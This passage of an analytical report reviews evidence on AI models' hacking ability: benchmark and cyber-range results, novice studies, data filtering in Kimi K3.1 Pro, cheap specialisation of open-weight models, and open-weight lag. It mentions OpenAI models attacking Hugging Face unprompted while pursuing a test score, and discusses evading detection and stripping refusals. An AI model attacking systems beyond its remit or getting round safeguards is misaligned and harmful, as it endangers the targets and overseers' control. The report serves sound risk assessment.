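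The last two rows show that Astra improved by 15 points at finding and exploiting flaws, but by only one point at avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an earlier round of tests, GPT-5.5 scored 54% at avoiding detection and Sol scored 56%. So three successive models have scored between 51% and 56%, with no sign of a trend. Astra failed 2 of the 22 short tasks on every attempt. Both presumably tested avoiding detection, since Astra had perfect scores on the other two skills.

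This fits the forecast, but 22 tasks are very few to spread across three skills. Difficulty of checking also may not explain the flat scores. Irregular's tasks involve getting past existing security tools, and a program can probably detect whether a tool raised an alarm, so a developer could train a model for this part of stealth. The scores may be flat because ordinary coding gives models no practice at hiding.

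### AISI's hardest simulated network

In late 2025, AI models in general still seemed weak at long attacks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described models that could write correct commands but lost track of the network they were in, drifted from their plan and struggled to recover from dead ends. Irregular warned against assuming these limits would last.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, tests those abilities. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately weak route for models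 to find.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

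With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is very probably above 75%. How well it would do elsewhere is much less certain, because all the runs attacked the same network and the conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the main differences from a real intrusion:

- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network.
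- The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them.
- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search, but also fewer ways in.

The foothold matters for the claim that the models can break in from outside, which AISI plans to test separately in the next version. The foothold matters less for the next stage, where the models had to find their own route through a network with no planted weakness. AISI says they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. It considers the result a minimum estimate of their ability, and agrees with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking.

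The weaknesses that Irregular described in 2025 thus proved short-lived, at least in this setting. A long attack involves many decisions that are hard to judge individually, but the attacker can check whether the attack reached its goal. Zero Energy provides no evidence about stealth, because nobody was there to detect the models.

### RAND's test of what novices could do

A model's skill matters more for misuse if people without that skill can use it. RAND, a US research institute, first studied this with novices and people with a technical background. They had eight hours for a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and some had help from the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

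RAND's researchers later tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two models that were publicly available in April 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They gave it simple instructions with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

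Despite the title, no novices took part in the second test. Its conclusion about them rests on how little the researchers had to do, which is persuasive for these challenges, but a test with actual beginners would be stronger evidence. The two tests also differed in both the quality of the models and how they got feedback. A chatbot relies on its user to run each suggestion and report the result, whereas an agent runs the code and sees the result itself. That direct feedback may account for much of the improvement, and RAND's design can't separate its effect from that of a better model. In at least one case, the agent also had an unplanned advantage because it built on progress that a different model had left in the target system.

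RAND's challenges had no defenders either. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding people who can detect and counter an attack, but note that such tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Irregular plans a cheaper version for FrontierCyber, in which the model must reach its goal without setting off specified alarms.

### Evidence from real attacks

Attackers have already used AI against organisations with defenders. In GTG-1002, a hacking campaign that came to light in 2025, a model did much of the technical work for a skilled team. According to Irregular, people still chose the targets, checked the model's work and made the important decisions. The checks were needed because the model sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. This division of labour matches the forecast well, although a single campaign may reflect the team's habits as much as the model's limits.

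In most of the evidence since then, humans have still chosen the targets. Testers set the goals in FrontierCyber and RAND's challenges, so those results don't measure a model's judgement about what is worth attacking. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI says did not involve Astra, OpenAI models attacked a company nobody had told them to attack, but they were pursuing a test score, which is an unusually checkable goal. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but probably not to change their goals. If that is right, a model's poor judgement about targets would hold attackers back very little, because they already know what they want.

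Real attacks increased later than test scores did. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding and fixing flaws at a record pace, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements could be true if attackers were using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, but the NCSC gave no figures that could show whether they were.

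The attacks were unsophisticated. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that good basic security could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The AI tools searched quickly, thoroughly and cheaply, which let attackers find old mistakes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. So these attacks did not yet visibly involve discovering new flaws, the ability that FrontierCyber measures.

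The NCSC also described the tools as noisy and therefore easy to detect, which agrees with Irregular's flat scores for avoiding detection. But the NCSC can report only on attacks that somebody noticed, so its evidence would look much the same if some AI-assisted intruders were already good at hiding. It warned that future tools might be built for stealth.

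## Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking skill from general training

If hacking skill is a by-product of ordinary coding practice, a developer can't avoid it just by not teaching a model to hack. In 2026 two companies published evidence on whether the skill arises this way. Anthropic described where it thinks Mythos Preview's skill came from, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared versions of its Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without hacking material.

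### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026. In a technical post that day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to hack. They attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at repairing flaws.

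The change from Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, was abrupt. Anthropic's tests included writing exploits for known flaws in Firefox and finding crashes in roughly a thousand open-source projects, with the crashes graded on five levels of severity. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from ExploitGym, a university-led benchmark of 898 known flaws.

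| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source projects: crashes at the two mildest levels | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source projects: complete control, the most severe level | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: intended flaws exploited within two hours | 15 | 157 |

Mild crashes roughly doubled, while working exploits in Firefox rose ninetyfold. A general improvement can produce such uneven gains because an exploit is a chain of steps that must all work. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes a ten-step chain in 0.6% of attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 35% of attempts, almost 60 times as often. For a two-step task, the same improvement slightly more than doubles the success rate, from 36% to 81%. The percentages in this example are invented,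 and real steps aren't independent, but it shows that working exploits can increase sharply without a sharp improvement in any single skill.

Mythos Preview also improved at many things other than hacking. Bennett (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Preview* that the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. On problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the score rose from 42.3% to 97.6%. In the model's system card, its main safety report, Anthropic described a "striking leap" across many benchmarks.

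The general jump also looks similar in size to the hacking jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* used an index that combines many benchmarks and concluded that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. That would put Mythos Preview four months or more ahead of the usual pace in general ability. This falls within Epoch AI's range for its lead in hacking, so there is no clear sign that hacking improved faster than other abilities.

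We would expect the two jumps to coincide if Anthropic's explanation is right, but they would also coincide if Anthropic had added more hacking practice to a larger and better training run. The same ambiguity affects a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports both advances in coding and problem-solving and much better results than Claude Opus 5 on almost all its hacking tests.

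### From repairing software to attacking it

Carlini and colleagues' search for unknown flaws shows how hacking and programming skills overlap. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it had a flaw to report or concluded there was none. Programmers look for ordinary bugs in much the same way.

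| Step | What ordinary software training rewards | How an attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Finding the part of a project that causes a reported bug | Finding the part that handles data from outsiders |
| Predicting behaviour | Working out why an unusual input gives a wrong result | Working out which input would make the program break its own rules |
| Using tools | Running programs, debuggers and tests | Running the same tools to see whether a flaw is real |
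| Testing a guess | Changing the code and running the tests again | Changing the input and running the program again |
| Recovering from failure | Dropping a repair that doesn't work and trying another | Dropping a blocked route and trying another |

Although the verifier scores only the end result, training strengthens everything the model did in a successful attempt, including the habits in the table. Most of those habits are just as useful for breaking into a program as for repairing it.

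Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, showed the same habits when tested on attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compared it with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. K3 was better at keeping track of a long attack, interpreting feedback from tools and recovering from failed approaches. These strengths, none of them specific to hacking, led Irregular to rank K3 as a substantially more reliable attacker.

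Some of Mythos Preview's successes can't be recall from training data. It found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, so no text could have described it. Cheng and colleagues also report an exploit whose plan Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote a hacking benchmark, had once discussed privately with another expert. The two had dismissed the plan as too complex, and no public information about the technique existed. The model had presumably still read a lot about how attacks work in general, so security texts may have helped it in both cases.

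The overlap changes the verifiability argument slightly. A developer doesn't need to reward successful attacks in training, because ordinary code already provides plenty of checkable practice. When the model attacks a program, it gets feedback from the program itself. Carlini and colleagues say that a standard memory-error detector perfectly separates real memory bugs from imagined ones, and that all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real. How fast a dangerous skill grows may therefore depend on how easily developers can check the nearest harmless skill. For writing exploits, that skill is debugging, but no common programming task is as close to staying hidden in a network.

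### Moonshot's comparison

Moonshot's experience is more informative than Anthropic's statement because Moonshot changed the training data and measured the result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing in the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the data for "mid-training", a late stage of learning from text, and to the security tasks in reinforcement learning.

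Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights but said it did not want them to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). So it removed security material from both training stages and kept general coding tasks. It also trained a version without these cuts for comparison.

Moonshot tested the models on an in-house benchmark of real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Antipov (2026) describes the conditions in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, an article on a Russian security site. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had to build an exploit that retrieved a hidden piece of text. It had up to three attempts and no strict limit on time or tokens. Because these conditions are generous, the scores don't carry over directly to real attacks.

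*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% without the cuts to its hacking skills and 81% with them.

The full gain over K3 was therefore 57.2 percentage points, and the released model kept 47.7 of them:

(81.0 − 33.3) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 83%

This share probably overstates how much of the gain the released model kept, because allowing three attempts hides differences between models that usually succeed eventually. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the scores imply a success rate per attempt of about 13% for K3, 42% for the released model and 54% for the version without cuts. By that measure, about 72% of the gain remained. The effect of the cuts looks even larger when measured by unsolved tasks, whose share doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

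The benchmark also appears to be very small. Constantin reports a fourth score, 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, and all four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19). If there were 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro solved only two fewer after the cuts, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much. The released model would have solved ten more tasks than K3, which is much harder to attribute to luck. Moonshot's evidence that K3.1 Pro gained a lot of skill despite the cuts is therefore stronger than its evidence that the cuts had any effect.

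### Why the comparison can't settle the cause

Attributing 83% of the gain to general training and the other 17% to security material would require a fourth model, which Moonshot didn't report.

| | General training as in K3 | Much more general training |
|---|---|---|
| With security material | 33.3% (K3) | 90.5% |
| With security material removed | Not reported | 81.0% |

We put K3 in the top row only because we assume its training included similar security material. Without the missing model, we can't tell how much security material contributes at K3's level of training, or whether it matters more or less as general training grows. Security material and general training may also substitute for each other. If either alone were enough to reach about 80%, removing just one would barely lower the score, and the one removed would look almost useless.

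The cuts may also have been incomplete. Antipov says Moonshot excluded part of the material on finding flaws and attacking systems. Maier says the cuts affected mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the model could still have learned about hacking during its original pre-training. Some coding tasks also teach security without mentioning it. For example, a task about fixing a crash in a program that reads images could pass a filter and still be good practice for finding security flaws.

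K3.1 Pro's ordinary coding also improved much less than its hacking, which is another puzzle. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. A five-point gain in coding looks too small to explain a 48-point gain in exploits. Small improvements at each step compound over a long chain of steps, which could account for the difference, or the coding benchmark may not measure the skills that improved most. Some security practice may also have remained in the training after the cuts.

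A better experiment would give several copies of the same model the same amount of further training. One group would train on everything, another on everything except the security material, and a third on everything except an equal amount of randomly chosen coding material. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the effect of removing the security material from the effect of having less to train on, or of whatever replaced that material. Repeating each run would show how much the scores vary by chance, and an outside group could do the testing.

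Independent tests have at least confirmed that the released Kimi K3.1 Pro is good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new cyber ranges.

### The case for direct training

One objection to the by-product explanation is that developers do train models for security work. *Antares* (2026), a paper on models that locate flaws in code, lists several small models trained on security texts. One of them, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, was also trained through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes MAI-Cyber-1-Flash as Microsoft's answer to the big security models. Brumley's business supplies hacking environments, which also suggests that some buyers train models on them.

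These examples show that direct training is common, but they don't show that the strongest general models depend on it. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because the leading companies rarely say what is in their training data. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Mythos Preview may have had some security training too, even though Anthropic says it did not "explicitly train" the model to have these skills. Maier writes that nobody at Moonshot had trained the model there to hack on purpose, yet its reinforcement learning included security tasks. When training includes hundreds of kinds of task, a developer might honestly regard the resulting skill as a side effect.

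K3 is the strongest evidence against the simple explanation that hacking skill is a by-product of coding skill, because it codes very well but hacks poorly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was far behind the best American models at exploits. It suggests that the reason may be distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable from performing certain hacking tasks, so a model trained on its outputs would see far more good code than good exploits.

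If that account is right, a model can copy another model's coding skill without also gaining hacking skill. But after Moonshot gave K3 much more practice of its own, with security material removed, its exploit score more than doubled. That gain is hard to explain unless general practice contributed a good deal, even if the filtering missed some security tasks.

### Removing facts and removing skills

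Moonshot's cuts are an example of data filtering, in which developers delete hazardous material before training so that the model never learns from it. Months before Moonshot published its figures, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that filtering would fail against hacking. They say the main danger comes from general reasoning and coding ability, which let a model work out attacks on software it has never seen and look up missing information as it works. They add that a filter has to catch nearly everything, because an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally.

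Their argument depends on the difference between a skill and a fact. A model can learn to debug from many harmless programs, so deleting texts about hacking leaves most of its practice material in place. A fact established by experiment, such as how a particular virus behaves under certain conditions, may appear in only a handful of papers. If a developer deletes them all, the model can't recover the fact by reasoning.

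Filtering should therefore work better against dangerous biology than against hacking, at least where the danger comes from specific findings or methods. It would work less well against the general skills biology needs, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed, because models can learn those from harmless research. Filtering out facts also helps less once a model can search the internet or a user can paste in the missing paper. Moonshot tested only exploits, so its results can't show how much better filtering would work against dangerous biology.

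The cuts seem to offer little protection against hacking, because extra attempts take little effort when a program can check the result. If attempts succeed independently at the rates worked out above, an attacker using the released K3.1 Pro would need five attempts to match what the version without cuts achieved in three. The cuts could offer more protection than this calculation implies, since some tasks may be beyond the released model however often it tries.

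Moonshot's stated aim was modest, and the cuts achieved it on Moonshot's own benchmark, where K3.1 Pro scored lower than V4.1-Flash but would have scored higher without them. Moonshot also wanted to keep some of the hacking skill, because organisations can use an open-weight model to find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody checks. Deeper cuts would have made the model less useful for that, and probably worse at ordinary debugging.

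One advantage of filtering over training a model to refuse is that a skill the model never learned can't be unlocked. But K3.1 Pro still has most of its hacking skill. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot removed, and Antipov notes that nobody yet knew how hard it would be to restore the lost skill.

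## Attackers training their own specialised models

Someone who wanted to restore the hacking skill that Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro, or add more, would need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In most fields that means paying experts to write answers or mark the model's work, but in hacking the target shows whether an attempt worked. An outsider can therefore take an open-weight model, have it practise hacking and train it on the attempts that succeed, without an AI company's staff or private data.

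The check is useful even to an attacker who does no training. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 89%, and the check shows which attempt succeeded. Without a check, the attacker would have to pick one of the ten answers blindly, and the chance of picking a good one would still be about 20%.

The outsider still needs a capable model, some computing power and practice targets, which somebody has to build. Three studies give an idea of what this costs and how much skill it adds.

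### Under $36 of computing

Wei and colleagues, the Princeton-led group that set out why hacking suits repeated self-improvement, tested the idea on an open-weight coding model from 2024. The model got no help from human experts or a stronger model. With one attempt at each of 36 hacking puzzles, it initially solved 58%, or about 21. Eight GPU-hours of self-improvement, which cost less than $36, raised that to at least 29, a relative increase of more than 40%.

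Most of the gain came from repeated attempts. The group compared five ways to spend the budget, and the best was to let the model revise its own instructions after each failure and try again. Retraining the model on its own successes also helped, but less for the same amount of computing. The most efficient method therefore needed hardly any knowledge of machine learning. It did need retries without penalty, so an attacker facing a live system would have to rely on slower preparation beforehand.

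The puzzles were easy, since they came from a contest for high-school students. The comparison also favours the improved versions, which had several attempts while the original model had one. That is fair for an attacker who has a copy of the target, but it shows the value of retrying more than any growth in the model's skill. Extra attempts also raised scores on two harder sets of puzzles, with diminishing returns, but the group did not repeat its fixed-budget comparison on those sets.

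### A small model for one kind of attack

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised model trained at TU Wien in Vienna for privilege escalation, which means going from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine. Attackers usually do this after breaking in. The researchers' purpose was defensive, since many organisations want to test their own machines without sending sensitive data to an outside company, but an attacker would value the same privacy.

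The group started with an open-weight model of 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The test had twelve scenarios, each attempted ten times, with a limit of 20 rounds. A round is one reply from the model plus any commands it runs.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
| Small model after training | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
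| DeepSeek V4 Flash, open-weight | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.1759 |

The specialist succeeded nearly as often as Claude Opus 4.7, at about one eighty-third of the cost per success. With a limit of five rounds, it succeeded 78.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for Claude. In an earlier study of the same scenarios, a professional security tester solved about 75%, taking roughly five minutes on each. Normann and colleagues put the cost of training the specialist at $121, which the savings over using Claude would cover after about 700 successes.

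The $121 covers only the computing for the final version. It leaves out the versions the group rejected, the researchers' time and the work of building practice tasks, which took security expertise. Experts don't have to mark attempts when the check is automatic, but someone still has to create targets to attack. Other people can reuse those targets once they exist.

The specialist's skill was also very narrow. Ten of the twelve scenarios used new examples of types of weakness that the model had practised, and it solved all ten every time. It also solved an eleventh that it could already do before training. The twelfth involved a type of weakness that the group had deliberately left out of the practice, and the model solved it in 2 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved that one every time, as did a larger open-weight model with no special training. If six of the twelve scenarios had been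 unfamiliar and the model had managed 20% on each, its score would have been 60%.

DeepSeek V4 Flash weakens the economic case for specialising. It is a general model that anyone can download, and it did better than the specialist while costing only 2.2 times as much per success. An attacker would need about 47,000 successes to recover the $121 through the specialist's lower cost per success. The specialist's remaining advantage is its smaller size, because V4 Flash needs about twenty times as much memory and won't fit on a consumer graphics card.

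V4 Flash also contributed to the specialist's training. Of the 52-point improvement, only 14 points came from reinforcement learning. The other 38 came from an earlier stage that relied on the larger model. So an outsider who trains a small specialist still partly depends on the general progress of open-weight models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test in 2025

The third study used a much stronger model and assumed a much richer attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with good engineers and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could retrain a model but not build one from scratch.

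For hacking, retraining had almost no effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance. On five simulated networks, neither the original nor the retrained model completed anything without hints. Other methods added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker working on a private copy of the software might accept that, but hundreds of failures on a live system would attract attention.

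The Vienna model improved a great deal and gpt-oss barely did, although both had automatic checks. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work independently, so it had less left to gain. Another is that the Vienna group trained for a few types of weakness and tested mostly on those. Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with hacking itself: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. More hacking practice didn't fix these problems, but better general training might have, which fits the evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro that much of a model's hacking skill comes from general practice.

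The study dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to current models. OpenAI's o3, which beat every version of gpt-oss on the hacking tests, also completed none of those networks without hints. Newer open-weight models have far fewer of the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss. Specialised practice might add more to them than it did to gpt-oss, or it might add less because they have already had more training.

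The answer also depends on who the attacker is. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should state their assumptions about attackers' money, skills and patience before they test an open-weight model, because they can't withdraw the model once it is released. The three studies show why these assumptions should be stated, since the attackers imagined or implied in them range from someone with $36 to an organisation with a seven-figure budget.

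### What an outsider lacks in biology

OpenAI's biology results contradict the forecast less than they first seem to. Retraining substantially raised scores on many biology tests, even though biology has no check as good as hacking's. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and getting better at using a web browser. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused them all. It never refused in the hacking tests, and browsing helped it make progress on only 4% of the hacking tasks, so neither change could raise its hacking scores much.

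Removing a model's refusals exposes knowledge it already has, and browsing finds knowledge that other people have published. Neither requires the model to learn from experiments. The retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which is closer to practical skill, despite training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others.

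The training also needed question sets that an outsider would struggle to assemble. OpenAI combined public and internal sets, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of them took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Each new practice target in hacking can confirm a success automatically, whereas each new biology question needs someone who already knows the answer or an experiment to find it. A model trained on written answers can learn to match them, but it gets no signal when they are wrong or leave out something that matters in the lab.

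Wallace and colleagues also reported that OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's early training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model without that cut. This suggests that data filtering achieves little if it only reduces the amount of material on a subject. It is weak evidence about removing hazardous facts altogether, because half of a large collection probably still contains most of the facts in it.

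An outsider who cannot specialise a model for biology can still wait for a better general one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on biology and hacking tasks. In both areas, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models (those available only through their developers), and it refused none of the tasks. Weak feedback in biology is therefore a much bigger obstacle to specialising a model than to waiting for a better one, at least for biology that a computer-based test can measure.

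### How long an attacker has to wait

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) counted the months between the release of closed models and of later open-weight models that performed about as well. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's hacking index and found a similar lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

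| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | Best models of early spring 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
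| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new AISI ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

The lag is longer on The Last Ones than on short tasks, although AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence. The five-month figure also understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags, because on The Last Ones it did worse than a model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best even then. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

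AISI warned in July that it couldn't tell from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That month, NIST published tests in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the strongest models averaged 20. But in December AISI reported that K3.1 Pro had become the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5's release in June, so AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

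Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. A week earlier, AISI had published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, so the best closed models were already well ahead of what K3.1 Pro had matched.

A steady lag means that open-weight models are improving about as fast as closed ones. The faster both improve, the larger the skill gap that a given lag represents. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months gives closed models horizons 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those of open-weight models. If they double every 2.2 to 3.0 months, as The Decoder reported from AISI's July data, the same lag would make them roughly 2.5 to 9 times as long.

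Open-weight models don't appear to catch up unusually quickly in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on general benchmarks, a shorter lag than any in the table. Constantin reported that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training, which may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain the lag of GLM-5.3, which comes from another company. These comparisons use different tests, though, so a gap of a month or two between them means little.

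### Specialising against waiting

Most attackers have done better by waiting for stronger open models than by training their own. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not complete even simple simulated networks without hints, despite OpenAI's best efforts to make it better at hacking. Ten months later, attackers could download GLM-5.2, which got as far through The Last Ones, another simulated network, as the best closed model of the previous November. Because the two models were tested on different networks, the comparison shows that open models improved but not by how much.

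Waiting also lowers the price. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less. The saving with GLM-5.2 was smaller, at $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The Vienna specialist's 83-fold saving is larger than either, but it applies to only one kind of attack.

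A general open-weight model can already turn published security fixes into working exploits. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines the period between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the model worked autonomously, in a controlled setting, on a browser with more than 200 million users. Because the fixes showed roughly where the flaws were, this tests exploitation much more than discovery.

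Specialising still makes sense for an attacker who wants to repeat one task many times or who must run the model on modest hardware. Attackers can also combine it with waiting, because each new open-weight release gives them a better model to train. The evidence so far suggests that outsiders can cheaply specialise a model for hacking if the task is narrow and somebody has already built the practice targets. It doesn't show that a cheaply specialised model can match the best closed models at hacking in general.

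In June, Tom Uren (2026) concluded from the spread of these models that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking models from malicious users. His article, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed on this with the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). K3.1 Pro's results support his view of the trend. But a delay of about five months still gives defenders time to repair their systems, so restricting the strongest models has some value even though it is temporary.

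### Little evidence of criminal specialists

There is little public evidence that criminals train their own hacking models. The best-documented change that outsiders make to open-weight models is the simpler step of removing their refusals. Wallace and colleagues note that many such models have public "uncensored" versions of this kind. Removing refusals makes a model more likely to help an attacker but no better at hacking.

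Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) opens with a summary of recent intrusions carried out largely by AI. These include the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the break-in at Hugging Face, and attacks in August 2026 on government organisations in an Asian country, reportedly by Chinese actors. The summary doesn't attribute any of them to a model that the attackers had trained themselves. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, sells security services and has an interest in making the threat sound urgent, so the omission is slightly stronger evidence that it knew of no such case.

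Criminals may have little economic reason to train their own models. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security writer Adrian Sanabria (2026) says attackers clearly use AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out some steps of an attack, but he has seen little sign that they routinely use it to create attacks on unknown flaws. They still make money from flaws that are years old, and he expects criminals to avoid extra work unless something forces them to do it. Training a model and building targets for it to practise on are both extra work.

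Specialised models would also be hard to spot. Anthropic and OpenAI can catch people misusing models that run on their own servers, but nobody monitors a model that runs on an attacker's computer. Investigators would see only the commands it sent, and those might look the same whether they came from a specialised model, a general open-weight model or a person.

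## The Active Site trial: did AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

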